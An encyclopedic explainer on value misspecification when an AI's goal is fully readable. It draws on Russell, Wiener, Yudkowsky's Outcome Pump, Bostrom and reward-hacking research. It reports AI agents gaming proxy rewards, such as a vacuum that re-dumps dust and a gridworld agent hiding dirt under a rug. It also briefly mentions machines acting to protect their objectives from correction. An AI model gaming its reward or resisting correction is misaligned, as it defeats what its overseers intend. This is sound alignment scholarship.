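# Value misspecification in fully readable utility functions

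## Readable goals and the ways a goal can be wrong

Value misspecification is a mismatch between the goal designers give an artificial agent and what they, or the people they act for, want from it. It can arise whether the agent learned its goal from data or a person wrote the goal out line by line for anyone to inspect. Some people argue that AI would be easier to control if its goals were readable in this way. An old reply is that reading a goal shows what the machine will pursue, but not whether its designers want that.

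### Outcomes, utilities and rewards

An outcome is one complete way that things could turn out. For a machine that acts over time, it is a trajectory: a whole course of events, such as a single drive from start to finish. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, where a higher number means that the agent prefers it. Plans rarely guarantee their outcomes, so the agent compares them by expected utility, which weights the utility of each outcome by the probability that the plan brings it about and adds up the results. If utility is grams of dust, a plan with a 90% chance of collecting 50 g and a 10% chance of jamming and collecting none has an expected utility of 45. (A plan here may be a full rule for what to do in each situation; the technical literature calls this a policy.)

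Many designers write a reward function instead, a rule that scores each step of the agent's behaviour. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out how the two fit together. At each step t the reward function R takes the current state s, the action a and the state that follows, and returns a number. In the simplest case, where later rewards count as much as early ones, the utility of a trajectory τ is the sum:

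U(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(s_T−1, a_T−1, s_T)

Anyone who writes a reward function also writes a utility function, perhaps without realizing it. Knox and colleagues prefer to examine the sum of the rewards, because they find the consequences of a goal easier to see over a whole drive than over one step.

An optimiser is a system that searches for the action or plan that scores highest under its goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) adds that the scoring rule must be explicitly represented inside the system. Under this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, so good results don't prove that it is one. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it is not an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything.

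### Written goals and trained ones

A readable goal is a utility or reward function written so that a person can inspect every term the agent will pursue. Most modern AI does not work this way. Roy (2024) explains in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that programmers used to encode a sequence of instructions, whereas designers now choose the objective, the data and the learning method, and an optimisation algorithm finds the connection weights of a neural network.

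The objective used in training can be readable even when the trained network's goal is not. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, people often write the reward function by hand. The training algorithm uses that function to select among possible networks, but the finished network need not contain it. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which a network learns to run mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. A network that heads for doors and a network that heads for red things earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the first would go to the doors and the second to the furniture. Reading the reward function would not show which of the two networks the training had produced.

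This kind of opacity has prompted proposals to return to goals and specifications that people design. One reason, given by Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, is that testing alone cannot give very high confidence in a system that poses serious risks, so engineers need a thorough understanding of its internal design. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to connect them. The specification can be read as a utility function with only two values, acceptable and unacceptable. ARIA, a British public research agency, has a similar aim. In *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the thesis of a research programme, it seeks a scientific consensus that "AI with quantitative safety guarantees" is a viable line of development.

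### Three questions that are easy to run together

Even if such a design succeeds, one can still ask what goal its designers wrote, whether the machine pursues that goal, and whether it is the goal people want.

With a readable design, anyone can read the goal its designers wrote. The machine is also meant to pursue that goal, because the search that picks its actions uses the same function people have read. However, a programming error or a trained component inside the system could make the machine pursue a different goal. Reading the function also doesn't establish whether people want the goal, which is roughly why engineers separate verification, the check that a system meets its specification, from validation, the check that the specification was the right one.

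Hubinger and colleagues make a related distinction for trained systems. Inner alignment means closing the gap between the training objective and the objective the trained system ends up with. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended. Using a readable goal to drive the search directly is an attempt to eliminate the inner gap, but it does not change the outer gap.

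In practice, either gap can occur without the other. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order in a simulated world, where a bot that knew the order went ahead of it. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe the reward. The reward function was correct throughout. Readable goals are a remedy for this kind of failure. The opposite failure, in which a machine pursues exactly what its designers wrote but they wrote the wrong thing, can occur without a neural network.

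### When the best plan under the goal is a bad plan

U is the written goal, and V is the intended values, meaning the score that the designers, or the people they act for, would give each outcome on seeing it, whether or not anyone wrote V down. The analysis needs both functions because, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out, the preferences often belong to a designer while a separate agent does the maximising. Misspecification is a mismatch between U and V that changes which outcomes rank highest, so that the plan with the highest expected U scores badly on V. A mismatch in units alone, such as grams in U and ounces in V, does no harm because the ranking of plans stays the same.

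*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes the same gap as one between an ideal specification, what the designer intended, and a design specification, what the designer implemented. The design specification includes the training environment and the learning algorithm as well as the reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes judging how badly a plan does by comparing it with a baseline policy, such as typical human driving. If the plan that maximises the written reward earns less true reward than the baseline, the designer may be better off using the baseline.

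Russell and Norvig (1995) give a small example in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They suggest judging a vacuum-cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, but warn in a footnote that a clever agent could then bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition, the agent instead dumps the dirt it has already collected and cleans it up again.

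The numbers in this example are invented. Let U be the grams of dust collected during the shift. The floor holds 50 g, and one pass collects all of it. The machine can also empty its bin onto the floor and start again, collecting 500 g in ten passes. For V, the later edition suggests points for a clean floor, perhaps with a deduction for electricity. Suppose each pass takes 48 minutes, so ten passes fill the shift, and let V be the number of minutes the whole floor is clean, minus 5 for the electricity used in each pass.

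| Plan | U (grams collected) | V (clean minutes, less electricity) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay switched off | 0 | 0 |
| Clean once, then stop | 50 | 427 |
| Clean ten times, emptying the bin on the floor between passes | 500 | −50 |

Every line of U is clear, with no hidden term and no bug, yet the machine picks the ten-pass plan, which leaves the household worse off than if the machine had never started. The King Midas story follows the same pattern, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. A better search procedure would not help, since the search has already found the best plan under U. Knox and colleagues make the general point that a perfect optimisation algorithm is only as good as the measure it optimises.

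In a footnote, Russell and Norvig give a sensible reason for writing such a goal, which is that weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is. The amount of dust collected is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, and it is a fairly good one as long as the bin stays shut.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a similar example on a learning agent. A simulated robot moves about a five-by-five grid with four dirty squares and a disposal bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The written reward counts the squares that a cheap sensor does not register as dirty, so covering a square earns as much as cleaning it, while the true objective counts only dirt that reaches the bin. Osei first ran two hand-coded plans on 20 random layouts. The plan that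 only covered dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing, while the plan that carried dirt to the bin scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 pieces on average. Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor's reward, with added hints for finding the dirt and the bin, and it ended with a score of 23 and no deliveries. That score makes the network look somewhat better than it was, since an untouched grid already earns 20 of the possible 24, and it comes from one final run on one layout. The experiment is decent evidence that a learner can find the loophole unprompted, but it does not show how often this happens.

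### What the page leaves out

Whether U is the wrong goal in the dust example depends on what the owner wants and what the machine can do. If U and the machine stay the same but the owner is a manufacturer who wants to wear out a test motor by running as much dust through it as possible, the ten-pass plan is the right one. If U and the original household stay the same but the machine has a bin that only a person can open, it can collect no more than 50 g, which takes a single pass. U still ignores electricity, so the machine might go on to make nine idle passes over a clean floor, but even then V would be 382.

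Whether a goal is misspecified therefore depends on the text of U, the values V, and the set of plans the machine can carry out, but a reader of U can see only the text.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define this dependence precisely. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the functions rank some pair of those policies in opposite orders. This test is stricter than the definition of misspecification used here, because a reversal counts even between two policies that are far from the best. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. If the written reward counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, no reversal is possible. If it counts only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the written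 reward (1 to 0) but lower on the true one (1 to 2). An omission can therefore be harmless or not, and the number of omitted items is a poor guide to which.

Their general result is that hackability depends on which policies the agent can use. If it can use any policy, including those that choose actions partly at random, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same score. If the agent is restricted to a finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist. A proxy that is safe for an agent with few options may therefore become unsafe when the agent gains more options, even if the proxy's text stays the same.

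The person who writes or reads U has to guess at those options. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) treats a written reward as a product of the user's beliefs about the agent and its capabilities, and gives the example of a supervisor who is confused about what certain buttons do. No reward function would both lead the agent to the desired outcome and look correct to this supervisor. The error is in the supervisor's beliefs about the situation, so reading the reward more closely would not reveal it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe a more ordinary problem, in which designers make sure the reward works in the training scenarios they have in mind, but the agent later meets a new type of terrain.

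*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formally models such an asymmetry. Once the designer's true preferences are fixed, the written reward carries no further information about the actual environment, while the agent learns the environment and then picks the policy that maximises the written reward in it. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from the agent's competence. The model covers both goals that people code by hand and those that a system infers from data, so being readable does not by itself exempt a goal from this danger.

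V is hard to determine for a different reason: it depends on whose values it represents. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, nearby residents, regulators and manufacturers among those with a stake in how an automated car drives, and they note that the proper weights may differ between regions even for the same car. The same written goal could therefore be good in one city and misspecified in another.

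### A weak claim and a strong one

The old reply to advocates of readable goals has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that reading U is not enough to establish that the best plan under U scores well on V. This seems hard to deny, because how well the plan scores depends on V and on which plans are available, and the text of U contains neither.

In its strong form, the reply is that reading U gives no information about whether U and V conflict. The dust example already counts against this. Someone who has owned a vacuum cleaner can read "grams of dust collected", remember that the bin opens, and see the problem. The reader's knowledge of V and of the machine's options comes from elsewhere, but the text shows where to apply it. A defender of the strong form could answer that the example is unusually easy, because the relevant part of V is obvious and the plans fit in a three-row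 table. With richer values, and a machine that finds plans no person would think of, the text might be of little use. But driving is at least a harder case than dust, and Knox and colleagues report that they found flaws in published reward functions for driving by examining the functions themselves, which should be impossible if the strong form were true.

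## The case that a goal can be read and still be the wrong goal

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell (2019) uses the story of King Midas as a warning about AI. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he got exactly that. He found out too late that "everything" included his food, his drink and his family, and he died in misery and starvation. The wish is one short sentence with no hidden clause. In the terms of the dust example, U counts objects turned to gold, V includes eating, and the plan that does best on U leaves Midas with nothing to eat.

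The Midas story shows that a plainly stated goal can be wrong, but not that the mistake was hard to find, since Midas knew that he had to eat and that he would touch his food. People who use the story against readable goals need a further reason to think that careful designers would also miss the flaw, or would see it and fail to repair it. Norbert Wiener, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom each supply part of that reason.

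### Obedient machines

Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he applies the label to planners that minimise a cost and learners that maximise a reward, and notes that control theorists and economists work the same way. In *Human Compatible*, he writes of the "impossibility" of defining human purposes correctly and completely, but in the paper he says only that this is "seldom possible" in the real world. The milder claim is easier to defend, because Russell himself makes an exception for puzzles and artificial environments such as a simulated chessboard.

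In Russell's account, a machine can be dangerous without disobeying. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, quotes him describing a robot that "has some objective and pursues it brilliantly", and destroys mankind because the objective is the wrong one. Russell (2022) adds in *If We Succeed* that people would have put the objective there themselves, so the danger does not depend on a machine becoming conscious and inventing its own goals.

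Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, had reached a similar view by thinking about programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, these programs could beat the people who had written them. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, expected that learning machines would one day help decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. They would have to practise on a war game, because collecting enough experience from real wars would probably wipe out humanity first. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but sacrificed national survival, even though any officer could have read the scoring rules beforehand.

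His peacetime example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt from the stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener compares such machines to the literal-minded magic of folk tales. In "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes for £200. His son then dies in the machinery at the factory where he works, and the company sends £200 as consolation. The wish specified the sum but not where the money should come from. Another of Wiener's tales, about a genie released by a fisherman in the *Arabian Nights*, fits less well because the genie has vowed to destroy the fisherman and so acts from malice, not literalness. A reader drew this distinction in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. The reader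 wrote that genies in fiction often trick people on purpose, but that another kind of agent acts only to achieve its goal and tramples on people's unstated goals as a side effect.

Wiener's warning concerns machines so fast that people cannot step in before the action is complete. With those, he writes, we had better be sure that the purpose we put in is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He also worried that designers would lose track of how a learning machine reached its conclusions, but his examples do not depend on this opacity. A factory owner who understood every line of the program would still go bankrupt if the sales figures reached him six months late.

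### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a device with no mind, called an Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the owner chooses heads and flips a coin, the coin comes up heads. The device cannot break the laws of physics, and if the chosen outcome is too improbable, the time machine breaks down first. In his example, the owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and the owner, who uses a wheelchair, cannot go in after her.

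The user can also grade outcomes by giving each one its own probability of a reset. With a 99% chance of a reset for heads and 1% for tails, the odds on a fair coin go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The coin example implies a general rule. If P(o) is the ordinary probability of an outcome o, and r(o) is its reset probability, then

new probability of o = P(o) × (1 − r(o)) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all outcomes)

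The factor 1 − r(o), the chance of escaping a reset, does the job of the written goal.

The Outcome Pump does not understand English, but it has a scanner and some pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, has the software select her whole body, and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. This goal is fully readable, since it consists of a single measurable distance. When the user presses Enter, the gas main explodes and the blast throws the mother's shattered body into the air, away from the building's former centre.

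An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the chance of escaping a reset grows tenfold with every 10 metres, and only four things can happen.

| Course of events | Chance without the device | Distance from centre | Relative chance of escaping a reset | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside and dies in the fire | about 95% | 0 m | 1 | 0.95 |
| A rescuer carries her out | 0.1% | 30 m | 1,000 | 1 |
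| She falls from a window and dies | 5% | 30 m | 1,000 | 50 |
| The gas main explodes | 0.001% | 100 m | 10,000,000,000 | 100,000 |

The explosion starts as the least likely of the four and ends up with more than 99.9% of the probability.

In Yudkowsky's story, the user then patches the goal so that a reset is almost certain if the building's materials spread over too large a volume. This time the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. In the table, the patch removes the last row, and the fall accounts for about 96% of the remaining probability. The fall and the rescue put her equally far from the centre, so they score the same under the written goal, and the fall is ordinarily more likely.

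The device also has an Emergency Regret Button. Every goal automatically includes a near-certain reset of any future in which the user presses it, which seems to spare the user from listing disasters one by one. When the user reaches for the button after the explosion, a flaming beam falls from the sky and crushes them. The safeguard penalises button presses, which are only a proxy for regret, so it treats a horrified user who cannot reach the button the same as a delighted user who does not want to press it. Among the futures with an explosion, it even shifts probability towards those in which the user is dead or injured, because it resets those in which the user presses the button.

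Yudkowsky argues that the user wanted the mother to stay alive but wished for her to be farther from the centre of the building. He thinks that adding her survival to the goal would still not be enough, because the user also cares about her health, her state of mind and any harm the rescue does to other people. He concludes that no wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe, a claim that rests on his wider theses about the complexity and fragility of value.

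In May 2024 he added a note at the head of the essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had once expected superintelligent machines to have great difficulty understanding or predicting human values. He calls that description of their view false and points out that the central example does not involve an AI. He says the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of the shortest full description of them. That complexity affects how much one would have to get a superintelligence to want, which he distinguishes from what it could understand. The note fits the original story, in which the device does exactly what the user entered without understanding anything. Whether a machine that does understand people would behave differently is a separate dispute.

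### From smiles to happiness

Bostrom replaces the device with an AI in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014). John Danaher's essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies presents the chapter as an answer to what he calls the careful programming objection. The objection is that sufficiently careful programmers could give a machine only goals compatible with human flourishing, and have it pursue them safely.

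Bostrom begins with the goal "make us smile". The programmers may be picturing jokes, but the machine paralyses people's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles, which achieves more smiling than jokes would. They then try "make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles". The machine instead stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles, which the new wording allows. The programmers then drop outward signs and ask the machine to make us happy, so it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. Bostrom suggests that even this would be a rather inefficient way to maximise pleasure, because the machine could copy people's minds into computers and replay a minute of drugged ecstasy for ever, as long as the copies counted as "us".

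Changing the goal from smiling to happiness fixes more than adding the clause about muscles, because it replaces the proxy with something people want for its own sake. The result is still bad, since people also care about what makes them happy and what else they do with their lives. Bostrom accepts that the machine might know nobody meant this result, but in his example its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

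Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, blames the programmers' vague wording. Before a machine could pursue "make us smile", someone would have to decide what counts as a smile, whether to maximise the number, duration or intensity of smiles, and who "us" refers to. A careless answer might lead the machine to produce a lot of smiling corpses. Wolf-Brenner says the machine hardly deserves the blame, like someone who makes a ham and cheese sandwich for a guest without knowing that the guest is vegetarian.

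Bostrom's examples can fairly be criticised as illustrations of readable goals, because a slogan in English is not yet a utility function. But making them precise would not fix them. A goal that adds up the minutes each living person spends smiling is exact, and it still favours paralysing people's faces into smiles. The Outcome Pump's goal was exact from the start. The argument also doesn't depend on any fault in the machine, which does what people told it to do in every one of these stories.

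Wolf-Brenner also criticizes Bostrom's definition of perverse instantiation, which is satisfying a goal in a way that violates the programmers' intentions. People use AI largely because it finds solutions they had not thought of and so could not have intended. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game astonished him, and the program estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Nobody calls that move perverse, even though the programmers did not intend it.

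Judging plans by V deals with this difficulty. Move 37 helped win a game within the rules, which is what AlphaGo's designers wanted, while a city of paralysed faces would horrify the people who had asked for smiles. Designers who forbade every surprising plan would also lose the good ones.

### The argument in premises

All these stories follow one argument:

1. The machine carries out whichever available plan scores highest under its written goal.
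2. The goal omits or misdescribes something that its designers value.
3. Some available plan sacrifices what they value and scores higher than any plan they would accept.
4. The designers do not notice this plan when they write and read the goal.
5. Nobody stops the machine before it does serious harm.

If these premises are all true, a goal that people have read and approved harms them. The weak form of the old reply requires only that such a case be possible, but a warning about real machines also requires that the premises be likely.

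Advocates of readable goals can hardly object to the assumption that the machine faithfully pursues the written goal, since they hope to build such a machine. Under that assumption, opacity plays no part in these failures, because Midas, the user of the Outcome Pump and Bostrom's programmers can all see the full goal.

Designers could, however, build a machine that aims for a good enough result instead of the highest score. Danaher reports Bostrom's objections to two versions of this idea. If the goal is to make a number of paperclips within some range, the machine can never completely rule out failure, so it may keep building equipment to check. If the machine stops searching once it finds a plan with, say, a 95% chance of success, the plan may not be one a person would find sensible.

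A modest target helps in the burning building. Suppose the user gives equal credit for any distance of 30 metres or more and none for less. The explosion then loses its huge advantage, but the fatal fall is still 50 times as likely as the rescue.

How often goals omit something important depends on the task. In Go, winning by the rules covers nearly everything the designers want from a move, while getting a person out of a fire involves many more things that people care about. Yudkowsky's claim that a wish is safe only if it includes a whole morality therefore seems too strong for small tasks. His example of wishing for a coin to land heads looks harmless.

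To cause harm, an omission also needs an available plan that exploits it. Russell goes too far in *If We Succeed* when he writes that a highly competent machine and people's imperfect ability to state their preferences are all it takes to "assure catastrophe". Some omissions are harmless, as the house-cleaning robot of Skalse and colleagues showed. He has a better case for saying that harmful plans will often exist, since an optimiser will often push whatever its goal leaves out to extreme values, as he notes in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014).

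The last premise, that nobody intervenes in time, is false for most household machines. An owner who comes home to a vacuum cleaner spreading dust can switch it off. The premise is more plausible for Wiener's fast machines, and for those that Russell expects to act in advance to protect their stated objectives. People may not get a chance to undo a mistake in the objectives of such machines.

### Why people miss the bad plan

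Reading a goal may not be enough to make it safe, because designers might not notice in time that a bad plan would satisfy it. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people do not even consider plans whose results they rate as extremely bad. Someone asked to save a woman from a fire might help or pretend not to hear, but would never think of blowing up the building. "Get my mother out of the building" therefore sounds safer than it is. Danaher attributes people's failure to consider such plans to innate and learned "biases and filters" that a machine may lack.

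On this account, a reader who imagines how a machine might fulfil U unknowingly screens the possibilities through their own values, V, and thinks only of plans that do well on both. The reader therefore misses the plans that U permits and V forbids, which are the ones they most need to find.

Yudkowsky supports this with a case from biology. Some early biologists, including V. C. Wynne-Edwards, held that if natural selection favoured groups with small populations, animals would evolve to restrain their breeding. When researchers enforced that kind of selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. The selection criterion was clear, but the biologists had pictured only the solution they would have used themselves. This is a single example, and Yudkowsky admits that the answer is obvious in hindsight.

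People can also miss a plan because there are too many to think through. Wolf-Brenner imagines a simulated mouse with three possible actions and up to ten moves, which gives 88,572 sequences if order matters. He also describes an experiment in which AI agents played hide and seek in a simulated world. The seekers learned to get over the hiders' shelters by surfing on crates, which the researchers had not anticipated. The way the simulation handled movement made this possible. Better self-knowledge would not have helped the researchers predict it, because nobody's moral feelings would have ruled out surfing on a crate.

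The thought experiments are weak evidence that people overlook bad plans, because a person came up with every plan in them, including Yudkowsky's gas main and Bostrom's electrodes. Danaher raises this on the programmers' behalf, arguing that if Bostrom could foresee the paralysed faces, surely they could too. Bostrom answers that even when people think hard and find no bad plan, they should still worry that a superintelligence will find one. That is reasonable advice to a project that could endanger everyone, but it isn't evidence about any particular goal, because it would apply equally to a goal with nothing wrong with it. Danaher says he doesn't know what to make of so many far-fetched possibilities, though he allows that an advanced AI might make them probable. Thought experiments can't show how often careful readers miss a flaw, which is an empirical question.

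### What a patch removes

If the designers find a bad plan and forbid it, the machine takes the plan that scores next highest under the same goal. The ban doesn't correct how the goal ranks the remaining plans. If the utility function U ranks three terrible plans above the first acceptable one, the designers have to exclude all three. A single ban can exclude many plans at once, as a ban on explosions does, so the number of bans needed depends on how many different kinds of bad plan rank above the acceptable one.

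Yudkowsky explains why the list tends to grow. People reject a plan to blow up a burning building with their mother inside because they foresee that she would die, not because their brains contain a ready-made rule against it. The patch forbids that plan but leaves out the reason, so it doesn't rule out other plans that would kill her. He compares this to teaching a machine arithmetic by entering facts one at a time, such as fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one, without giving it a rule for addition. Bostrom's clause about facial muscles has the same weakness. People would object to losing control of their faces, but the clause forbids only one way of causing that.

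This explanation also suggests a better patch, which is to put the reason into the goal. If the user had required the mother to be outside *and alive*, only the rescue, of the four outcomes in the table, would have met the goal. A competent designer would probably think of that after the first disaster, if not before. Yudkowsky replies that the goal would then need more conditions, because the mother might survive with terrible burns or the rescue might cost someone else's life. Still, a goal that includes her survival is much better than one that includes only distance, and surviving with burns is better than dying. Although his examples show that patching may never be finished, they do not show that each repaired goal is as dangerous as the one before.

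Gradual repair needs someone to survive each failure and learn from it. Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter lists the lack of a second try as a defining feature of the failures Bostrom fears most. The user under the flaming beam doesn't get a second try either, while the owner of an ordinary vacuum cleaner can keep correcting its goal for years.

One participant in Grace's reading group proposed a patch meant to make further patches unnecessary. The machine should make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people, disturbing or destroying the world, or preventing it from going on as usual. The participant argued that this goal has no perverse instantiation, because any perverse plan would stop the world from going on as usual. They added that if a machine cannot understand that condition, there is no reason to think it would understand "make 10 paperclips" either.

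This clever proposal avoids the endless list, but it now depends mostly on the phrase "as usual", and nobody has written down what that covers. Making ten paperclips uses some steel and electricity, so the designers must decide how much disturbance to allow and which changes count. If they allow none, the machine cannot make a single paperclip. If they leave the phrase in English for the machine to interpret, its goal depends on an unwritten interpretation, and the design loses part of the readability that was supposed to make it safe.

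### Would a competent designer write such a goal?

The goals of maximizing distance from a building and maximizing smiles are exaggerated examples, chosen so that a reader can see the flaw within a paragraph. No competent designer would ask for either, but the argument requires only that a more sensible goal can have the same kind of flaw. A longer goal has more places where such a flaw could go unnoticed.

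Researchers have also proposed goals close to the caricatures. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training a system to recognise positive emotions in people's faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent machine to bring about as many of those emotions as it could. This goal resembles "make us smile", although it would have been only partly readable because it relied on a trained recogniser.

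Russell's favourite commercial example is the software that selects content for social media. Companies typically design it to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that such an algorithm can do better by changing users' preferences than by satisfying them, because it is easier to choose items that predictable people will click on, and people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Competent engineers chose this goal, which is short, measurable and commercially sensible. The evidence for the harm is limited. *Human Compatible* blames these algorithms for a resurgence of fascism, while *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism.

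The objection has some force against the stories as predictions, since real designers test their machines and revise their goals, which Midas had no chance to do. But competent designers can still choose the wrong goal. Specialists also wrote the published reward functions for driving in which Knox and colleagues found flaws.

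## Why human values are hard to write down completely

Yudkowsky's claim that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe rests on two theses that people often confuse. The first, complexity of value, is that human values have no short description. The second, fragility of value, is that leaving out one part of human values can destroy most of the worth of the result.

### Why neither thesis implies the other

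*Complexity of value*, a wiki entry on the web forum LessWrong, illustrates fragility with a telephone number. Dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. The example also shows that something can be fragile without being complex, since ten digits are a very short description.

A thing can also be complex without being fragile. A photograph of a gravel beach takes millions of bytes to record, and no simple rule would reproduce it exactly, but a few thousand wrong pixels would hardly change how it looks.

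The effect of leaving out one value depends on how the values combine. Suppose that V, the intended values, has ten components, each scored from 0 to 1, and that a machine pursues a goal containing only nine of them. It raises those nine to 1 and lets the tenth fall to 0. The result scores 9 out of a possible 10 if V is the sum of its components, but 0 if V is their product, even though both versions of V take the same amount of space to write down.

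Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example of the second kind. Suppose an exact definition of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. An AI given 950 of those bytes might produce none of the value, instead of 95% of it, if the missing 50 held the requirement that someone be conscious to experience the good life.

### Measuring the length of a description

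The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that prints a million sevens fits on one line. A program that prints the record of a million coin flips almost certainly has to be about as long as the record itself. The choice of programming language matters little, because translating from one language to another adds only a fixed length.

This measure has little to do with how intricate something looks. *Complexity and Intelligence* explains that a whole universe can have a shorter description than one planet in it. A short program could run the laws of physics and produce everything, but picking out one planet takes further instructions to locate it. A simple goal can also produce an intricate world, as the title of *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* suggests. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might build elaborate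 mines and factories.

To apply the measure to a person's values, we can treat them as a table that lists every possible outcome with the score the person would give it on seeing it. Nobody could write out the table, but a program could return the score for any given outcome. If judgement is something a brain does, such a program exists in principle, because it could simulate the person's brain looking at the outcome, and so the values have a finite description. The complexity thesis is that no short program gives nearly the same scores.

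Arbital restricts the thesis to descriptions that designers could use. A fairly short program might find human values by re-running all of evolution until it produced a species much like humanity. But the program would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. Nobody could learn human values by reading its code, either.

One good short program would refute the thesis, but proving the thesis is much harder because no general method finds the shortest program. Arbital relies partly on a counting argument. Most 1,000-byte strings have no shorter description, and it says that fewer than one in 1,024 can fit into 990 bytes. The true share is far smaller. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ such strings and fewer than 2⁷⁹²¹ programs of up to 990 bytes, so fewer than one string in 10²³ could be compressed that far.

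However, that calculation applies to strings drawn at random, and human values were not drawn at random. Tables of planetary positions also look long and irregular, but Newton's laws reduced them to a few lines. Arbital accepts that finding out facts has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. This is why brains that evolved to find fruit trees could later discover general relativity. Arbital claims that values have no such core, but counting random strings cannot show whether that is true.

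### Frankena's list

Better evidence comes from what people value. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, cites Frankena's *Ethics* in arguing that human values are complex. The longer version is named for its conclusion, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*.

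If people want freedom, friendship and the rest only because these things make them happy, a single term for happiness would be enough. Arbital suggests a way to test this. A machine designed to maximize human happiness may well make people slightly freer if that is all it can do. A far more powerful machine could produce more happiness by making a vast number of brains and setting each one to maximum happiness. If you'd object to that future even though it contains more happiness, then happiness is not all you value. Reactions to such a strange scenario may not be very reliable, but the test separates what people want from the usual means of getting it.

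The list of human values fits in a paragraph, so it does not by itself show that those values are complex. In a program that encoded the list, most of the length would come from details the list omits. The program would need a rule for distinguishing friends from flatterers to encode "friendship", and a theory of justice to encode "just distribution". It would also have to specify how much security people should give up for adventure. Arbital concludes that nobody could encode the list in one page of Python, though it offers this as an intuition, not a proof.

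### Goals with one term

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of MIRI test shorter goals with a thought experiment. They imagine an all-powerful "Golem Genie" that will return in fifty years and ask for a set of moral principles. It will then enforce them literally throughout the universe, and nobody will be able to change them.

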